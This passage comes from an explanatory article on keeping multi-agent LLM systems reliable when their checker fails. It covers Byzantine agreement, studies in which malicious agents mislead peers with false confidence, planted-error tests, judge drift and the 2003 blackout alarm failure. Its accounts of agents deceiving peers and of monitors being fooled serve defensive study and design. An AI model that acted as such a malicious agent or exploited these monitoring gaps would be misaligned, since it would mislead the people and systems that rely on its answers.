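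To identify up to t faulty units from the verdicts, the system needs at least 2t + 1 units, and at least t others must test each one. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) credits the 1974 proof to Hakimi and Amin. If two of four units were faulty, they could vouch for each other and accuse the sound pair. The sound pair would do the same, so the verdicts would not show which pair was faulty. If only t − 1 others tested a unit, all of them might be faulty, so their verdicts could not establish whether that unit was faulty.

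Suppose five units, A to E, are arranged in a ring, and each tests the next two. A and B are faulty and return the most misleading results possible.

| Tester | Verdict on the next unit | Verdict on the one after |
|---|---|---|
| A | B is sound | C is faulty |
| B | C is faulty | D is faulty |
| C | D is sound | E is sound |
| D | E is sound | A is faulty |
| E | A is faulty | B is faulty |

An operator who sees only this table and knows that at most two units are faulty should look for a set of at most two faulty units that fits every verdict. Counting accusations would not identify the faulty units, because A and C have two each and C is sound.

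If C is sound, then so are D and E, and their verdicts mean that A and B are faulty, which is within the limit of two faulty units. If C is faulty, at most one other unit can be. E must then be sound, because either D is sound, which means E is too, or D is the second faulty unit. E's verdicts would then mean that A and B are also faulty, which exceeds the limit. So C is sound, and the faulty units are A and B.

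The two conditions are necessary, but some arrangements of tests meet both and still fail. *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) gives the full condition: for any two possible sets of faulty units, some unit outside both must test a unit that belongs to only one of them. The ring satisfies this condition.

The diagnosis depends on sound units testing accurately. Suppose D and E overlook the faults in A and B and call both units sound. The only set of two or fewer faulty units that fits the verdicts is then C and D, so the operator would remove two sound units and keep both faulty ones. Language models are often this inaccurate. The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study, for instance, judged programs correctly only about 53 per cent of the time.

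The assumption that faults are permanent is also a problem, because a language model that errs on one case in ten is neither sound nor faulty in this sense. Mutual testing suits the narrower job of finding an agent that has broken down, perhaps because somebody altered its instructions or its database connection returns old records. Peers can detect such faults by asking questions whose answers they already know.

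### Agreement despite faulty units

Sometimes a group only needs to agree on one value despite a faulty unit, without identifying which unit is faulty. Lamport, Shostak and Pease called this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982. Engineers call a unit Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different units. In a solution, all the non-faulty units must adopt the same value, and if they all start with the same value, they must keep it.

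Without signed messages, the working units in a group can be guaranteed to agree only if fewer than a third of all the units are faulty. Suppose one of three units, A, B and C, may be faulty. B sends A the figure 25, but C reports to A that B sent 40. Either B sent two different figures or C misreported what B sent, and A cannot determine which. With a fourth unit, A can receive one more report of B's message and take the majority. If B signed its messages and nobody could forge the signature, C could not misreport them and the one-third limit would no longer apply.

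*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) lists two further requirements. Exact agreement takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages. If some units cannot communicate directly, the network must stay connected even if any 2f units are removed.

None of these conditions requires the value to be true. If four researchers in the transport group all misread the study and report a 40 per cent fall, an agreement protocol that works perfectly will make them adopt 40 per cent. They would all count as sound under the protocol, because they followed its rules.

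The limit on faults becomes unrealistic if we instead count every researcher with a wrong figure as faulty. Ten units can tolerate only three faults, but if ten copies of one model read the same misleading sentence, nine of them might get the figure wrong.

### Can language models even agree?

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested agreement in an easy setting. Each agent started with a number from 0 to 50, saw the others' proposals in every round, and had no reason to prefer one number to another. The group succeeded if all the sound agents voted to stop within 50 rounds, having settled on a number that one of them had started with.

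In 600 runs without any faulty agents, the groups succeeded 41.6 per cent of the time. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. Success fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. Warning the larger model's agents that faulty ones might exist lowered their success from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. Groups that failed usually ran out of time, and they rarely agreed on a wrong number. If every agent had followed a simple rule such as "adopt the smallest number proposed", they would have agreed after one round.

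Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 sound agents and added faulty ones that pushed towards the extremes. In theory, agreement is possible with up to seven faulty agents. With two, agents running on a small Llama model agreed in only 1 of 10 runs at the usual settings. The researchers then had a program remove the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, taking as many from each end as there were faulty agents. With this filter, the agents agreed in all 10 runs. The filter also worked when it removed six proposals from each end, even though fewer than six agents, or none, were faulty.

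Both studies used small models and a task with no right answer. Anand and Pappas point out that the filter would also fail against faulty agents that propose plausible numbers. Even without such agents, it can remove a correct answer. If the correct figure is 25 per cent, and one researcher reports it while four report 40, removing the highest and lowest figures leaves three reports of 40.

Agents that debate a problem keep revising their answers, so they may agree in one round and disagree in the next. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes this temporary agreement from stable agreement. In its measurements, agents converged in 2.0 to 2.3 rounds on school mathematics and general exam questions, but needed 4.1 on average for harder competition problems.

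### Who decides which answers to trust

Written answers have no highest or lowest value as numbers do, so a filter for text has to rank them some other way. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks answers by the confidence of the agent that gave them. It reports success with six of seven agents faulty, far beyond the classical limit, which requires fewer than one third to be faulty. In its best result, one of the seven agents was right at first and all seven were right at the end.

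This result doesn't refute the classical limit, which assumes faulty units may behave in the worst possible way. The method works if wrong agents are less confident than correct ones, but a malicious agent can claim to be certain. The test used ten questions per task, chosen to separate strong agents from weak ones.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this attack and built an alternative called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent scores its own answer and the answers it receives, ignoring the senders' claims. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers that fall below its own, then answers again. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after six rounds of exchange, in networks of seven where every agent could reach every other. Each network had four strong agents. The other three were all malicious on HMMT-25, while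 on the other two benchmarks one was malicious and two were weak.

| Benchmark | Strong model | Trusting stated confidence | Scoring the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Scoring the answers protected the strong agents well, but the exchange did not always benefit them. On HMMT-25, all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents were right on every problem at the start, so a majority vote among all seven agents would have scored 100 per cent. After six rounds, a vote among the strong agents scored 93.3 per cent. The procedure also needs 91 model calls per question, compared with 7 for a vote on the first answers. The exchange is more useful to weak agents, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 55 per cent.

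The network must also be dense enough that filtering doesn't split it into groups that ignore each other. For any two separate sets of agents, at least one agent in one of the sets must have more than F neighbours outside its own set. Lee and colleagues prove that, under this condition and with at most F unreliable neighbours per agent, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee is useful only if the scores are accurate. An overconfident agent may reject right answers and stay wrong. Self-Anchored Consensus has every worker check answers as well as produce them, so, like mutual testing, it depends on how accurately the agents judge.

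*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) addresses a different weakness in many designs, where one agent leads each round. A faulty leader can delay the group or get it to accept a poor answer. The paper's design has no leader, but Lee and colleagues note that it relies on a set of evaluators to score the answers. The group therefore has several checkers instead of one, and a shared outage could still disable them all.

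### Local rules that repair the whole

Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, set no limit on how many units may be wrong at the start. A system is self-stabilising if, from any starting state, it is certain to reach a legitimate state after a finite number of moves. Each unit follows a fixed rule and sees only its neighbours.

For example, suppose several agents each schedule roadworks on one street, and crews must not dig up connecting streets in the same week. Then somebody scrambles the schedule. The agents take turns checking the weeks chosen by their neighbours, the agents for connecting streets. An agent whose week clashes with a neighbour's moves to a week that none of its neighbours is using. Such a week always exists if there are more weeks than any street has neighbours. Every move removes at least one clash and creates none, so the number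 of clashes falls until none are left. Computer scientists call this problem graph colouring, and *Efficient Heuristics and Machine Learning Approach for Fault Characterization* (2026) uses the same count of clashes to analyse how such systems recover.

*Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) contrasts this with methods that tolerate only a fixed number of faults. A self-stabilising system can recover from any number, but it may behave incorrectly until it does. The guarantee covers temporary faults, such as lost messages and corrupted memory. If new errors keep arising, the system may never reach a legitimate state and stay there. The share of its work that is wrong then depends on the balance between new errors and repairs, as in the earlier many-step model.

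The rules must also remain intact. A language model may misapply a rule it understood a moment earlier, so it is safer to have the model propose changes and let ordinary code apply the rule.

The hardest condition for language models to meet is that a wrong state must look wrong to some unit nearby. It is obviously wrong for two crews to have the same week, or for a percentage in the transport briefing to contradict the injury counts beside it. But if the researcher miscopies the 30 as 24, the counts do imply a fall of 40 per cent and a projection of 80. The false briefing then counts as a legitimate state, because each part is consistent with the parts beside it.

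### Which tasks can do without a checker

Groups can most safely do without a checker when the goal is agreement or consistency. Agents may need to decide which of them edits a file next, which copy of a document is current, or how to share out rooms and weeks. If the agreed choice satisfies the constraints, no outside fact can make it wrong. Fixed code should run the agreement process, because the language models often failed to agree by discussion.

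A group can also realistically correct itself without a checker on long procedures made up of small steps, such as copying figures from documents or converting records to a new format. A program can compare the outputs exactly, and the right output is usually the most common one. The third suitable kind of task is one where workers can test an answer more reliably than they can find it. For example, they can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. For all these tasks, premise 4 is false if the designers built in the extra workers, votes and rules beforehand. An operator whose checker has just failed may not have time to add them.

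These methods don't help when most of the workers share a misconception, when the error lies in a source they all use, or when no worker can recognise a good answer. Forecasts, policy advice and much research fall into this category. If one of three researchers miscopies the injury counts, the other two can outvote the mistake. But if all three assume that the lower speed limit caused the whole fall in injuries, voting won't reveal that a new bypass had taken traffic out of the town.

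## Noticing that the checker has failed

Adding workers, votes and rules takes time, so an operator needs to find out quickly that the checker has failed. Premise 5 is that nobody notices the failure, so nobody restores the checker or stops the work.

A failed checker can be mistaken for a working one that has found nothing to flag. The failure is easier to notice if the checker normally flags many outputs. The first checker in the one-pass model flags 24 per cent of outputs, so while it is working it has only a 0.4 per cent chance of passing 20 in a row, and anyone counting flags would soon suspect a failure. Better workers give a checker fewer errors to flag, so its failure can go unnoticed for longer. A working checker that flags one output in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of passing the next 1,000 without a flag.

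A checker that approves everything is even harder to notice than one that stops answering, because it still returns a verdict every time. The only sign of failure is that rejections have stopped, which would also happen if the workers had improved.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy was running its part of the grid without knowing that its alarm system had failed.

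Grid operators can't watch every reading at once, so they rely on software that alerts them when a line disconnects or a voltage leaves its safe range. FirstEnergy's software produced its last valid alarm at 14:14. The program then apparently stalled while processing one event, and new readings piled up behind it.

A second checker was out of action. MISO, the regional organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid, had a tool that estimated the grid's state every five minutes. Other software used the estimate to work out whether the grid would survive the loss of another line. At about 12:15 the tool gave a bad result because its record of one line was out of date. An analyst turned off the five-minute schedule to investigate, fixed the problem, forgot to turn the schedule back on and went to lunch. Someone discovered at about 14:40 that the schedule was still off, but by then the tool had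 the wrong status for another line. It was not back in full automatic operation until 16:04.

| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators heard |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm program fails | Nothing |
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP, a neighbouring utility, disconnects and reconnects | AEP calls at 14:32 to ask about it |
| 14:41–14:54 | Main alarm server fails, then its standby | Nothing; automatic messages go to the computer staff |
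| 15:05 | First major line fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server | Nothing; the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | Second major line fails | Calls from MISO, a nuclear plant and others |
| 15:41 | Third major line, the one shared with AEP, fails for good | AEP calls at 15:45 |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating | |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line fails and the blackout spreads | |

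The first three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, but the alarm failure deprived the operators of the time they needed to respond. According to the Task Force, by about 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late.

Even without alarms, the operators could still have learned a good deal about the grid. Most of the control system kept collecting valid readings, so an operator who knew that the alarms had failed could have searched the screens by hand, though slowly. Some of the paper charts in the control room had also gone flat. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the 14:27 fault, the FirstEnergy operator replied that he saw no problem because there had been no alarms. He took the lack of alarms as evidence against AEP's report, which came from a working system,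 even though his own alarm system had failed.

The computer staff knew that the servers had failed but did not know that the alarms had failed too. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics showed that all the expected programs were running, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving again. The staff and the operators did not combine their information until 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm.

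This is a single case, and it is well known because it ended badly. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before without causing a blackout. But the case shows that premise 5 can hold for well over an hour in a staffed control room, even while other people phone in evidence. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the industry's reliability council, the failed alarm system and inadequate tools and backups all contributed to the operators' lack of awareness.

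### Signals that the checker is alive

The simplest remedy is a regular "alive" signal, which engineers call a heartbeat. The checker might send a short message every minute, and a separate program would alert a person if three in a row failed to arrive. That program should run on a different computer, or one fault could stop both.

A heartbeat detects crashes and lost connections, but not a checker that is running without checking anything, as FirstEnergy's alarm program was after the restart. The alert must also reach somebody who can act on it. FirstEnergy's servers sent automatic messages when they failed, but only to the computer staff.

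A better signal includes evidence that the checker did the work. For each figure in the briefing, the fact-checker could return the passage it consulted, and ordinary code could confirm that the passage appears in the study. This would expose a checker that approves drafts without opening the study, but not one that misreads it.

### Planting known errors

To learn whether a checker still judges well, somebody has to give it work with known faults. The transport office could take old briefings known to be correct, change one figure in each, and mix them in with the real drafts. A separate program would record which drafts were planted, compare the checker's verdicts with that list, and remove the planted drafts before anyone used them.

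A checker that detects 80 per cent of planted errors will miss any given one 20 per cent of the time, so one miss is weak evidence that it has failed. The chance that it misses three in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, so three misses are good evidence that something has changed. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a working checker might miss all three errors if they are versions of the same subtle mistake.

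Partial failures take more tests to find. If the detection rate has fallen to 50 per cent, the checker will miss three planted errors in a row only 12.5 per cent of the time. With 40 planted errors, the office could raise an alarm if the checker caught 26 or fewer. That rule would raise a false alarm about a healthy checker about 2 per cent of the time, and would miss the weakened one about as often.

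The office should plant correct drafts too, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every planted error and appear perfect. The broken verifier in Xu, Zheng and Han's proof search in effect rejected everything in most rounds.

Planted errors tend to overstate the detection rate, but a fall in the share of them that the checker catches is still a warning. To estimate the real rate, people have to label some of the workers' own outputs. *DART* (2026) gives an idea of how many they need. Two annotators checked 200 outputs from a language model for explanations that amplified harm, and found 102. A model judge flagged 82 of those, or 80.4 per cent, and 15 of the other 98. Even with 102 cases, the judge's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 87 per cent.

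### How often to test

Suppose a checker fails at random, once per 1,000 hours on average, and nobody can tell until the next test. A failure is about as likely to occur early in the interval between tests as late, so on average it lasts for half the interval before anyone finds it. The share of time that the checker is down without anyone knowing is therefore about

failure rate × test interval / 2

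This approximation works when the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests is small. Undetected failures keep the checker down about 8 per cent of the time with weekly tests (one every 168 hours) and 0.05 per cent of the time with hourly tests.

The formula assumes that the test always finds the failure and that repair is immediate. If restoring the checker takes five hours, that adds about half a percentage point to its downtime, however often it is tested. With hourly tests, nearly all of the downtime would be repair time, so testing more often would help very little.

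At FirstEnergy, about 50 minutes passed between the last alarm and the failure of the first major line. A test every 45 minutes that sent a trial event all the way to an operator's screen would have revealed the problem before that line failed.

Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If the transport office plants three errors every hour, a working checker will miss all three more than once a week. Because the checker fails in only about one hour in 1,000, the chance that it has failed after missing all three is only 11 per cent. The office should then plant three more errors at once. If the checker misses those too, the chance that it has failed rises to about 94 per cent.

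### When a model judge changes

Model-based checkers can also fail gradually, or change when a provider updates the model behind them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies companies that use a model to score their product's answers. If the average score falls, the scores alone don't show whether the product got worse or the scoring model got stricter.

Li's solution is a set of "anchors", answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so if the judge's scores move away from the human ones, the judge must have changed.

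Li tested this by replaying stored data in streams of 1,200 answers. Partway through each stream, a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge. The new judge was more lenient on most criteria, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors, and one re-scored after every 20 answers, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams. With 200 anchors, and one re-scored after every five answers, it detected the change in all 60, typically after about 500 answers. On a second set of data, it detected the change in 50 of 60. These are good results for a small change, but 500 answers is a long delay if each one goes straight to a customer.

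Li says the more common method is to run a statistical test on the most recent scores after every new observation. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with every test. On the first set of data, this method raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that a bettor ever multiplies the starting stake by 100 is at most 1 in 100. There are ten bettors, one for each direction in which each of the five criteria could move. The method raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100 times its starting stake, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent however long the monitoring lasts.

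A judge that becomes more lenient is harder to notice without anchors, because scores rise and a company that watches only for falling scores will think its product has improved. A checker that approves everything is the extreme case of such leniency.

Anchors don't reveal every failure. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which a judge stops agreeing with people because the cases it receives have changed. The judge may be the same, so it would give the old anchors the same scores as before. To detect this drift, people have to label recent cases as well.

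Indirect signs of quality are a poor substitute for known answers. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model's accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a conversation. The consistency of its answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64 over 100 turns, but mostly after accuracy had already dropped, and consistency even rose during part of the decline in accuracy. None of the early-warning tests in the study met the study's own standard. The model was doing the work rather than checking it, but someone who judged a checker by the consistency of its verdicts could also miss a loss of accuracy.

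### A standby checker

A standby checker can take over when the main one fails, which shortens the repair time. It needs regular tests too, or the operator may not discover that it has failed until it is needed.

Suppose two checkers each fail on average once per 1,000 hours, independently, and the operator tests both at the same time every week. Each is down about 8 per cent of the time, and both are down together about 0.8 per cent of the time. That is higher than the 0.6 per cent found by multiplying 8 per cent by 8 per cent, because both are most likely to be down just before the weekly test. Testing them on different days reduces the overlap.

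A shared fault can remove most of this benefit. When FirstEnergy's main server failed, the system automatically moved its programs to the standby, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The standby failed 13 minutes later. A replacement checker should therefore start from a clean state and, where possible, use a different provider and different tools. If the fact-checker failed because a draft was too long for it, sending the same draft to an identical standby would probably make that fail too.

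### When the check uses the same broken tool

Checkers and workers often depend on the same tools. For example, a coding agent and its checker may both run tests in the same software environment. If the environment is faulty, the agent makes mistakes and the tests may still pass.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyses this situation mathematically. In its model, the shared tool is either healthy or degraded, and the group can't observe which. The group can use a check that relies on the tool, or one that takes more resources but works equally well whether or not the tool is degraded. After each step, the group receives a noisy signal, such as a mismatch between two results, that appears more often when the tool is degraded. The group uses this signal to update b, its estimate of the probability that the tool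 is degraded.

Their rule is to use the cheap check while b is low and switch to the robust one when b passes a threshold. If the tool's condition doesn't affect how often workers make new errors, and new errors are rare, the robust check is worth its price when

extra cost < cost of a missed error × chance that the input is wrong × gain in detection rate

Suppose running the basic check counts as a loss of 1 unit, running the robust check as a loss of 3, and missing an error as a loss of 20. Suppose also that 30 per cent of inputs are wrong. The robust check detects 90 per cent of errors. The basic check detects 80 per cent when the tool is healthy and 16 per cent when it is degraded, so if b is the probability that the tool is degraded, the expected detection rate is 80 − 64b per cent. Using the robust check instead reduces the expected loss from missed errors by 0.6 + 3.84b units per input.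 This exceeds the 2 extra units lost by running it when b is above about 36 per cent, so the group should switch well before it is sure that the tool is degraded.

If the robust check takes too many resources, a group with a degraded tool can do best by not checking at all. In the example, the check that takes fewer resources saves 0.96 units with a degraded tool but uses 1 unit, so the group would do slightly better without it.

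Anand and Singh simulated groups that followed the rule. In one scenario, 13.7 per cent of the work was wrong, compared with 18.3 per cent under the best fixed mixture of checks at the same cost. The rule gave no advantage when the signal carried no information, or when the same check was best in both conditions. The simulations test the mathematics with invented numbers, and Anand and Singh do not present them as evidence about real systems.

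The rule also covers only the present step, because in the model the choice of check doesn't affect future errors. In a group that builds on its own work, a missed error can lead to others. The robust check would then be worth more than the rule implies, so the group should probably switch to it earlier.

### Stopping or carrying on

Once there are signs that the checker has failed, somebody has to decide whether the work should continue. Continuing lets errors accumulate, whereas stopping delays good work. If the alarm was false, the delay achieves nothing. A simple rule is to stop when

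chance that the checker has failed × hourly harm from unchecked work > hourly cost of stopping

Suppose unchecked work does 500 euros' worth of harm an hour and stopping costs 100. The group should then stop if the chance that the checker has failed is above 20 per cent. In the example with hourly tests, three missed errors put that chance at 11 per cent, so the group should carry on while the office plants three more. If the checker misses those as well, the group should stop. If the second test took a day, or a single error could do lasting damage, it would be safer to stop after the first test.

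Stopping can cause harm. Cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand in Ohio would have left many people without power, but the blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much. Repairing the checker can be risky too. At about 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff considered a full restart of the control system, which was the only way to bring back the alarms. They decided against it because the grid was already in trouble and the operators would have had even less information during the restart.

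A default rule determines what happens when the checker gives no verdict and nobody has yet decided what to do. Stopping the work, called failing closed, suits payments, medical instructions and other actions that are hard to undo, and it makes the failure visible. Letting the work continue, called failing open, makes more sense when the work is urgent and errors are easy to correct later. Either way, the software should record "no verdict" separately from "rejected", or a broken checker will look like a strict one. Failing closed does not protect against a checker that approves everything, because that checker always returns a verdict.

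Many groups can stop only part of their work when the checker fails. The transport group could go on finding studies and drafting briefings while its fact-checker is down, but hold the finished briefings until a person has read them. Once the checker is working again, the office should have it check everything written since it last passed a test. If the tests are hourly, that means an hour's work plus whatever the group wrote during the repair. If they are weekly, it could mean more than a week's work, and some of those briefings will already have gone out.
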